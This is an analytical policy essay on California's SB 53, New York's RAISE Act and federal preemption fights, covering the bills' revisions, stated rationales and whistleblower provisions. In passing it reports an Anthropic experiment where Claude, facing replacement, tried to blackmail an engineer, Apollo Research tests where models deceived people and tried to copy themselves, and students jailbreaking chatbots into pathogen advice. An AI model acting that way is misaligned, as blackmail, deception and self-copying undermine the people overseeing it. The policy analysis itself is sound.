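After failing in Congress, the administration pursued part of its goal by executive order. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after California had enacted SB 53 and eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main measures. The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD funds not needed for building networks. BEAD is the federal programme that pays for broadband in places without it.

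Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite the president's order. The order could threaten states with lawsuits and lost money, but their laws would stay in force until a court or Congress overrode them. A president cannot repeal a state statute, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out within days of the order. Lehane had conceded nearly the same thing in his March footnote.

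The pressure worked better on a bill that had not yet passed. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, had written a bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. Like SB 53, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with almost 70 percent of the vote, which suggests that the fight did not hurt him with Republican voters.

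One developer, Musk's xAI, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as did the Justice Department. The act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans, not with catastrophic risk. Colorado replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, so the suits gave California and New York no indication of how their own laws would fare in court.

### Congress in 2026

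On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking it to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* noted that the document was four pages long and thin on details. Unlike the earlier ten-year moratorium, the framework did at least call for a federal standard.

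On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, it would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI, and their general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

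Distinguishing between building a model and using it is sensible in principle, because the same model goes to every state, while a landlord who uses it to screen tenants operates in a particular one. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate developers, which the draft would have stopped states from doing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze, which they warned the technology industry would use in court to get state measures struck down.

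On 10 June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). It also wanted mandatory independent safety testing of the most powerful models. Amodei took a similar position in 2025, but the federal requirement he asked for then was mainly disclosure.

Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Saxena, these companies would have to disclose facts about each model, set out how they would handle the gravest risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. States could not place "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside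 audits or incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of what the state frontier laws cover, but the bill would set federal requirements in place of state rules.

Trahan loosened the preemption clause after the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Her outline, released on 19 November, proposed floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute had displaced any state's frontier AI law, and the leading House bill no longer offered what OpenAI and Google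 had requested in 2025.

### One rule or many

The developers have a good argument for a single rule. A company trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country, so it cannot easily make a separate version for each state. If states disagree about what counts as a dangerous model or a reportable incident, the company must either satisfy all of them or follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from online safety that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, gave at a panel in December 2026. He said that some laws require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the collection of the information needed to do it. He added that small businesses are least able to bear the costs of such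 conflicts and might withdraw from some states.

His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. I would not put much weight on the estimate, which is also not specific to frontier laws.

 

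The same group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about one in nine. A tally of pending bills, like Lehane's 781, therefore greatly overstates how many rules a company will have to follow. Frontier laws also mostly don't burden small firms, because the threshold of 10^26 operations, used in SB 53, Fiefia's bill in Utah and the FRONTIER Act, leaves those firms out. So far, states have copied one another more than they have clashed, though the next legislature doesn't have to do the same.

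State legislators reply that they acted because Congress had not. Wiener said this about SB 53, and Fiefia said it on the same panel as Schruers, calling the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress could learn from. This argument was very strong against the moratorium, which would have suspended state law without replacing it. It is weaker against a bill like the FRONTIER Act. Fiefia thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he still objected to a three-year freeze, "a lifetime in AI", during which states could not respond to a danger that Congress had failed to foresee. Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

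Altman had also asked for federal rules in his 2023 testimony, but he proposed a licensing agency. In March 2025, OpenAI instead asked for a federal office that developers could choose to work with, and for immunity from state safety rules for those that did. A supporter of the 2023 proposal could consistently have opposed SB 1047 because it was a state law while asking Congress for something stricter, but OpenAI asked for something looser. Google and Meta are harder to accuse of inconsistency, since the extinction statement proposed no policy and Meta's leaders had not signed it. Anthropic also preferred a national standard, but it would not give up state laws until Congress had passed one.

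## On what grounds did California pass SB 53?

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill than the one Newsom signed. Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025 and amended it on 27 February, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025). That spring's version would have protected employees of AI developers who reported grave dangers and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for universities and start-ups. It did not require developers to publish anything about safety. Those requirements were added in July, after the Working Group that Newsom had convened when he vetoed SB 1047 delivered its report.

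The Senate passed the early version on 28 May by 37 votes to none. Staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition when they analysed it for a hearing in April. To support CalCompute, they cited a Washington Post article on the gap between companies and universities. Stanford's language-processing group had 68 of the specialised chips that AI needs, while Meta was aiming for 350,000. In his statement for the hearing, Wiener accused the new federal administration of "shredding the guardrails meant to keep Americans safe". He did not blame the developers or mention anything an AI executive had said.

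### The changes of July and September

Wiener added the transparency duties on 8 July. A large developer would have to publish its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, called a safety and security protocol. It would also have to issue a transparency report with each new model and tell the Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days.

The Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill on 16 July, again drawing on the Working Group. According to the California Legislature's analysis for that hearing, developers would have to disclose their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they start to treat a model as dangerous. They would have 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent threat. From 2030, they would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their plans. The committee chose that date to give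 an AI auditing industry time to grow.

The audit requirement lasted less than two months. The Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on 29 August, and the next version contained no audits. A larger rewrite followed on 5 September. In the California Legislature's analysis for the next hearing, staff listed thirteen changes since July, including the removal of the audits, and wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that the last round of changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

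| | Senate version (spring) | Assembly version (July) | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | No | Yearly from 2030 | No |
| Developers covered | At least $100 million spent on training a model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| People killed or seriously injured in a "catastrophe" | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
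| Maximum state penalty | None | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees | Employees and some contractors | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of safety incidents |

The lower casualty threshold broadened the law, but other changes to the definitions narrowed it. Under the July version, a model was dangerous if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. On a plain reading, that leaves out a gang that uses a model to plan an attack on the electric grid but directs the attack itself. Yet a shutdown of the grid was among the worst cases Wiener described to the committee six days after the rewrite. Legislators also narrowed the list of incidents that a developer must report. The theft of a model's weights,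 the numbers that make up the trained system, now counts only if it leads to death or injury.

### The official reasons

California's legislature often opens a law with findings, a list of reasons that it adopts along with the text. Findings impose no duties, but they are the closest thing to an official explanation of why a law exists. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, has sixteen findings, lettered (a) to (p).

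The legislature began its findings with California's lead in AI and the benefits it expected in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. In finding (c) it endorsed the Working Group's principles. It then found that access to information about what frontier models can do would increase public trust, and that greater transparency can advance accountability and competition. It described whistleblower protections as one of the "key instruments to increase transparency", and it wanted prompt reports of incidents so that officials would know about new dangers.

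In finding (l), the legislature credited the major AI companies with voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, but objected that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It therefore wanted mandatory, standardised reports. None of the sixteen findings quotes or names an executive.

In finding (j), the legislature recorded a "concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". It did not say whose concern this was, but the wording strongly suggests the Working Group, which had written of "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Wiener quoted that phrase in his statement on the July version. In finding (o), the legislature cited the Working Group again, together with testimony at its own hearings, as evidence that models were advancing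 in ways that could pose catastrophic risk. The law therefore rests on much the same fears as SB 1047 did, but the authority for them is a panel of academics that the governor had appointed.

The panel's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Citing them had a political advantage, because Newsom could hardly dismiss the conclusions of experts he had chosen to develop an alternative to a bill he disliked.

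### Whether anyone still quoted the executives

Wiener did not cite AI executives' warnings in his formal statements on the bill or in his testimony on 11 September. The closest he came was telling the committee that the dangers he listed had "sort of come out from the labs", according to the transcript published by CalMatters. He may have meant executives' warnings or the test results that developers publish. He may have quoted Altman or Amodei in an interview or a speech, but he did not rely on them when asking colleagues for their votes.

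The bill's co-sponsors did use the companies' warnings. They wrote in a joint letter that "large AI developers themselves warn that their AI systems could pose serious risks", and staff reprinted the letter in the California Legislature's final Senate analysis. The co-sponsors gave this argument half a sentence and named no one. They spent far more of the letter matching the bill to the Working Group's recommendations, one by one.

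In the July committee analysis, staff cited Altman's 2024 prediction that artificial general intelligence could be "a few thousand days" away and noted that Amodei expected it sooner. They also described the 2023 extinction statement as the work of several hundred experts, including the heads of major AI companies. But they cited Altman and Amodei only for their forecasts of when such systems might arrive, and added that some experts doubted these milestones were close or even reachable.

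Staff relied mostly on experiments as evidence of the dangers. In one, MIT students exploring whether chatbots could help people without specialised training got round the chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, got them to name four potential pandemic pathogens and advise on how to make them. In another, which Anthropic published, researchers told its model Claude that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and Claude tried to blackmail him. Staff acknowledged that these were research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk of AI escaping control. Even so, legislators can ask how an experiment was run and whether others can repeat it, which they can't do with a chief executive's fears.

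### The case for transparency

The Working Group argued that AI developers should have to share information about their models because they know more about them than anyone else. Committee staff quoted its statement that "frontier AI labs possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Supporters of SB 1047 had concluded from the same fact that legislators should listen when the companies sounded worried.

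The Working Group reasoned that a company may know about a harm and keep quiet. It gave the example of the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Because the argument assumes that companies follow their commercial interests, it does not depend on executives being sincere. It is stronger for a reader who suspects that executives' warnings were marketing, or that they later dropped the warnings for marketing reasons.

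Staff took the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. Governments may impose useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait. Newsom had raised the same difficulty when he vetoed SB 1047 and asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. Disclosure requirements let governments act before they have that evidence, because the disclosures help provide it. The Working Group recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and said this combination would add the most to what governments know.

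It also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. The final law follows this advice by excluding harm from information a model provides if the same information is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

Finally, supporters argued for a legal requirement even though the large developers already published safety plans. Wiener told the committee, "They've all made those commitments, which is great," and presented the bill as a way to make sure they had protocols in place. Billen went a little further, describing it as the first legislation to hold companies to promises they had already made.

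This argument is weakest on what happens after publication. Knowing about a risk does not reduce it, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Committee staff wrote that it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by publishing a poor plan and following it. Supporters have to hope that customers, investors, journalists or later legislatures will react to what they read. The legislature partly conceded this in finding (p), writing that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. SB 53 does not make reasonable care a legal duty, as SB 1047 would have done.

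### What developers must do

Each large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue, must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which July's version of the bill called a safety and security protocol. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

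With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

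Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, normally every three months. The July version of the bill would have made those assessments public. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the office, which will publish an annual summary of them from 2027 without identifying the companies. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

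OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to accept European or federal commitments in place of state ones. The law allows a limited version of this. A developer can satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has found at least substantially equivalent to California's.

### Insiders as witnesses

The whistleblower rationale is older than the rest of the bill and was already there when the Senate voted. In a letter for the April hearing, the co-sponsors wrote that AI researchers and engineers "will likely be the first to know" if a product is dangerous, but that their contracts may forbid them to tell anyone. Existing California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, which is often enough in older industries, where a serious hazard usually breaks some rule. But few rules applied to AI companies, so an engineer could have been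 fired for reporting a dangerous but lawful project.

Senate staff added that most government bodies lack the expertise to judge these models without help from company insiders. They wrote that whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense" when companies put growth or profit ahead of the public. At the September hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked whether people with bad intentions would care about following the law. Wiener conceded that someone could always go rogue. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, gave a better answer, that decent people at the companies could come forward.

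Employees are in some respects better witnesses than their chief executives. Both know the technology, but employees have much more to lose by speaking, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as publicity. They can also report on a particular model at a particular company, whereas Altman's fears in 2023 were about the entire industry and its future. A legislator who relied on employees would not need to worry about whether their employer had since changed its message. But someone must come forward, and that depends on how well the law protects them.

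### Whom the whistleblower section protects

The Senate's version protected employees generally. The July version also protected outside organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, along with their staff. The September version removed these contractors and replaced "employee" with "covered employee", which the law defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

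The narrower coverage fits poorly with the reasons supporters gave. The co-sponsors had argued for protecting researchers and engineers, many of whom build models without any formal responsibility for safety incidents. Legislators also removed contractors, including the outside testers most likely to find a dangerous capability, although the law elsewhere requires large developers to explain how they use such testers. Staff listed the removal of contractors among the September changes. They did not separately list the narrower definition of an employee, but gave it later in the same analysis. Nobody raised the definition at the hearing. Bauer-Kahan praised the section as allowing "individuals in these companies" to come forward, which is a broader group than the text covers.

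Wiener also described the section as broader than it is. He told the committee that the protections applied to smaller models as well, so that the principle of "see something, say something" would reach further than the rest of the bill. That is true of smaller models made by frontier developers, but the section does not protect employees of a company that has never trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold.

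The section gives the people it covers strong rights. They can take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. If an employee shows in a lawsuit that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. The section does not protect anyone for going to a journalist. Employees must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

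Other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place. Because SB 53 created new legal duties, any employee can now report violations of those duties under the general law. If a large developer skips a safety assessment that its published framework promised, for example, an engineer with no safety role can report this with legal protection, because breaking the framework is now illegal. But the same engineer might become convinced that the model could help someone create a pathogen, which is the case the co-sponsors had used to argue for the section. If the company has fully followed its framework, she probably has no protection under either law, since her employer has done nothing illegal and she is not a covered employee.

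San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that opponents strongly objected to the early drafts, which were heavily edited before becoming law. At an event that November, Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes. The committee released no direct communications with his office, citing an exemption that allowed it to withhold them but did not require it to. The public record therefore shows that legislators narrowed the protections after industry complained, but not who proposed the new definition.

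The section gives safety staff real remedies and leaves everyone else's existing rights alone, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it. But the critics are right that the enacted protection is much narrower than the argument for it. Most of the people who train a model have no new right to report a danger they see if it breaks no law.

Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, jointly argued that the bill's whistleblower protections were unnecessary because existing law already protected AI whistleblowers, and that terms like "substantial danger" were too subjective. They also said that existing protections depend on the reported conduct being illegal, which they favored because it drew a clear line. The bill's co-sponsors wanted to extend protection to whistleblowers who report dangerous but legal conduct.

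### The final votes and the developers

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8. No senator had voted against the bill in May. Alexandra Macedo, an Assembly member, voted for it in the Judiciary Committee on 1 July, before it had any transparency duties, and against it in September. California's legislators had agreed unanimously about whistleblowers and public computing, and most went on to support mandatory disclosure.

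Anthropic was the only frontier developer to support the bill publicly in committee. In a letter quoted in the Assembly floor analysis, it contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Like the co-sponsors, it cited the Working Group's principle of "trust but verify". It also argued that without a law, commercial pressure could lead developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure, whereas a common rule would keep competition fair.

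Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53. It said the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, so the law would mostly constrain companies that did less or later wanted to do less. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the law is demanding, but it supports the claim that the duties were practical, since Anthropic would have to comply with all of them.

The other large developers left the opposition to their trade associations. Dixon asked Wiener, who had met with the big platforms, why they had not taken a position. "I can't speak for them," Wiener said. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill as vague and speculative, and warned that it could push AI development out of the state. The other associations would have accepted the bill with further amendments. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before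 facing penalties, and they thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, although the law ties the size of each penalty to the severity of the violation.

The associations' best objection drew on the Working Group's advice against thresholds based on a developer's size. The Working Group had reasoned that small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 in July to spare start-ups, then raised it to $500 million in September. The associations were right that this departed from the Working Group's advice, but their complaint is harder to sympathise with because staff described the higher threshold as one of the changes made to satisfy the opposition. The legislature acknowledged the problem in finding (n), which says that smaller companies' models may one day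 pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 answered only one of the two main complaints in his veto message. He had wanted regulation based on evidence, and the new bill came from an expert report and was largely designed to collect more evidence. He had also objected to singling out large and expensive models, but that complaint applies at least as well to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for the richest companies. He more likely changed his mind because the duties were much lighter than SB 1047's, his own experts had recommended most of them, and his administration had helped negotiate the final text.

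## On what grounds did New York pass the RAISE Act?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's final votes on SB 53. The bill's sponsors had no expert panel appointed by the governor to cite, and California's Working Group did not publish its final report until five days later. They drew on several kinds of evidence, much of it from the AI companies.

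Alex Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. Bores wanted to revive some of the ideas in SB 1047, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. He has a master's degree in machine learning. After Palantir he worked at start-ups, one of which used AI to help banks fight money laundering, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

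### Three versions of the bill

The first text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), dates from 5 March. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report.

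A developer could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with little human involvement, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. SB 53 never contained such a ban. The ban went further than disclosure, because a developer would have had to hold back a model it found unreasonably dangerous.

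The March text also had a whistleblower section, which protected employees who warned the company or the Attorney General of a substantial risk of critical harm, "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks counted as employees, as did corporate officers. The section would have protected most of the engineers whom SB 53 left out.

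The text the New York State Assembly passed in June left out the audit and the whistleblower section but kept the ban. Bores introduced a third text in January 2026 to carry out a deal with Governor Hochul.

| | March 2025 (A6453) | Passed June 2025 (A6453-B) | January 2026 amendment (A9449) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No |
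| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | More than 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| People killed or seriously injured in a catastrophe | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
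| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty (first violation; later ones) | 5%; 15% of the cost of computing power used in training | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million; $3 million |

For the biggest companies, the June penalties were lower than those in the March text, though still severe beside California's. The March text would have fined a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a later one. The June text also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what someone else did with its model. It required that the developer's actions be a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable, and that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced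 the harm.

New York probably needed the whistleblower section less than California did. Section 740 of its Labor Law already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law. An engineer who thought a model could help someone make a pathogen could rely on that law. But section 740 deals mainly with retaliation, while the March section would also have forbidden developers to prevent employees from speaking up, for instance by contract, and required them to post notices of employees' rights. RAISE was one of only two frontier AI frameworks without whistleblower protections among those compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

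Whatever the legislators' reason for the deletion, it meant that Gounardes and Bores could not present their bill as a way to hear from insiders, as California's sponsors had done with theirs. They relied more on what the companies had published or promised.

### The case before the vote

When Republicans in Congress proposed the ten-year moratorium in May, the sponsors attacked it as "a 10-year regulatory vacuum". In *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), a statement dated 12 May, they accused its supporters of disregarding repeated warnings from "scientists, engineers, and international bodies". Their links included an Oxford University page about leading experts' warnings and Anthropic's published case for targeted regulation, so they were already citing Anthropic for its policy argument. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* later described New York as acting on the recommendation of companies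 like Anthropic, which had warned that federal action would not come fast enough.

On the day of the vote, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seat belt or airbags. The comparison suggests a stricter law than the one he was sponsoring, because governments set standards for seat belts, while under his bill each AI developer would have written its own safety plan.

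The background notes to his statement were more specific, citing the International AI Safety Report on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The notes linked to the system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which reports the company's safety tests.

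OpenAI's finding is better evidence for a law than an executive's fear of extinction, because it concerns particular models and a particular ability that corresponds directly to the weapons listed in the bill. A legislator could have asked OpenAI how it ran the tests. The finding also went at least mildly against OpenAI's commercial interest, since few customers are attracted by a product that might help make a weapon.

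The other company reports that Gounardes linked to gave his case weaker support. OpenAI's described misuse of its models, and Microsoft's described the disruption of a criminal network that abused generative AI. Gounardes cited surveillance of citizens in China, scams based in Cambodia and a "global cybercrime network". These harms were real, but nothing in his statement suggested that any of them came near 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They showed that safeguards can fail, which is some reason to worry about more capable models.

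The memo that accompanied the bill gave similar reasons, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law*. The memo cited tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which models tried to deceive people and to copy themselves. It also cited public statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that AI was rapidly approaching critical risk thresholds, and acknowledgements from within the industry that federal rules would not arrive in time. Warnings from executives and companies were therefore part of the formal case for RAISE, alongside experiments and expert opinion.

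According to MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025), Bores said that New York was about to do "what Americans have been screaming for" and require basic guardrails, and that his bill would make developers keep their promise to protect the public. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that he also described the bill as largely replicating commitments companies had already made voluntarily.

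People can accept this argument without sharing the executives' fears. It does raise the question of what the law would add if companies were already doing what it required. Gounardes answered that a company can drop a voluntary commitment when a competitor cuts corners, and that a legal commitment removes the temptation to do so.

### "Sam Altman is right"

On 31 July the bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, responded to Altman's July remarks on biological threats with a statement headed "Sam Altman is Right" and a subtitle calling on legislators to pass RAISE to prevent AI-generated bioweapons. They quoted his complaint that "the world is not taking us seriously" and replied, "We take these safety threats incredibly seriously," adding that this was why they had introduced the bill (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025).

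The sponsors were quoting a warning about biology that Altman had given only days earlier, so nobody could object that he had since abandoned the view. Their statement began, "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now." But the call for regulation was the sponsors' own, and the words they quoted from Altman did not ask for it. In May he had told senators that making companies get approval before release would be disastrous. RAISE did not require approval, so he might have accepted it, but his warning about biology does not show whether he did.

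In the same statement, they accused "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of paying for a disinformation campaign against the bill, then said that "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us." The contrast between the warnings and the lobbying was politically effective and could embarrass a company that did both, though Altman's remark did not make him responsible for what venture capitalists spent.

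The people they credited with warning the public included "developers, scientists, international bodies, the literal godfathers of AI". "Godfathers" usually means Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, though LeCun does not share the other two's fears of catastrophe. The background notes again cited the International AI Safety Report. They also quoted "one recent report" on the danger of waiting too long to govern AI, with a link to the report of California's Working Group, Newsom's panel. The New York legislature passed the bill before that panel had finished.

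### From warnings to promises

Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), a statement of 21 August, the RAISE Act's sponsors said the signatures showed that the claim that the most advanced developers could not follow rules like theirs was "a lie".

The code was good evidence that large developers could write safety plans and report serious incidents. It was weaker evidence that RAISE would be easy to follow, because companies might find New York's ban on unreasonable risk harder to interpret. Gounardes and Bores took OpenAI's signature on the code as proof that another set of rules was practical, while OpenAI argued in its letter to Newsom that same month that the signature made another set unnecessary. Both could be right if the rules were nearly the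 same.

When Newsom signed SB 53, the sponsors again argued that safeguards were feasible. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), of 29 September, they called the California law proof that safeguards were "both necessary and possible" and hoped that the two states could create a de facto national standard in the absence of federal leadership. That ambition is sensible given the two states' economic weight, but it made anything in RAISE that California had left out harder to defend.

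Bores quoted executives again in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion piece for Transformer, but mainly on competition rather than catastrophe. He wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had said clearly that they were in a race in which every second counts. He argued that a company in such a race faces pressure to skip safety steps when its competitors do. He said that companies had already failed to meet voluntary commitments and had undercut one another on safety.

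The argument that competing companies cannot be left to police themselves does not depend on executives continuing to warn of danger. In Washington, Altman and others cited a race in the industry as a reason for light rules, and supporters of this argument can use the same talk as evidence. They still need proof that competition has led companies to cut safety work, though, and a chief executive's remark that time is short doesn't provide it.

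Bores cited New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent, saying they used minimum standards and transparency so that careful companies would not lose out. These rules are a closer match for RAISE than seat belts, since they apply to how companies manage a risk. In late 2025 he also co-wrote an opinion piece, published by the state's labour federation, the New York State AFL-CIO (2025), which compared AI rules to building codes and to inspections for asbestos and lead, although by then the bill no longer provided for inspections of developers.

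Bores defended the ban by saying it was designed to avoid what happened when tobacco companies "knew that cigarettes caused cancer but denied it publicly", as quoted in Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). California's Working Group had used the same history to argue for disclosure. Bores drew a stronger conclusion, which seems fair, because cigarette companies did harm by selling the product as well as by hiding the research. To explain why the state should learn of incidents, he cited something Anthropic had made public two weeks earlier.

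Of these reasons, the companies' existing promises mattered most, because legislators had to decide whether the bill was reasonable and practical, and the promises showed that it was. For evidence of the danger, the sponsors relied most consistently on independent experts, citing the International AI Safety Report in June, July, August and December. They also used executives' warnings in a headline and in the bill memo, but the expert report, OpenAI's test results and the companies' commitments support the case without those warnings. Promises to publish plans could not justify the ban, however, which needed the evidence that a developer might knowingly release a dangerous model.

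### The opposition

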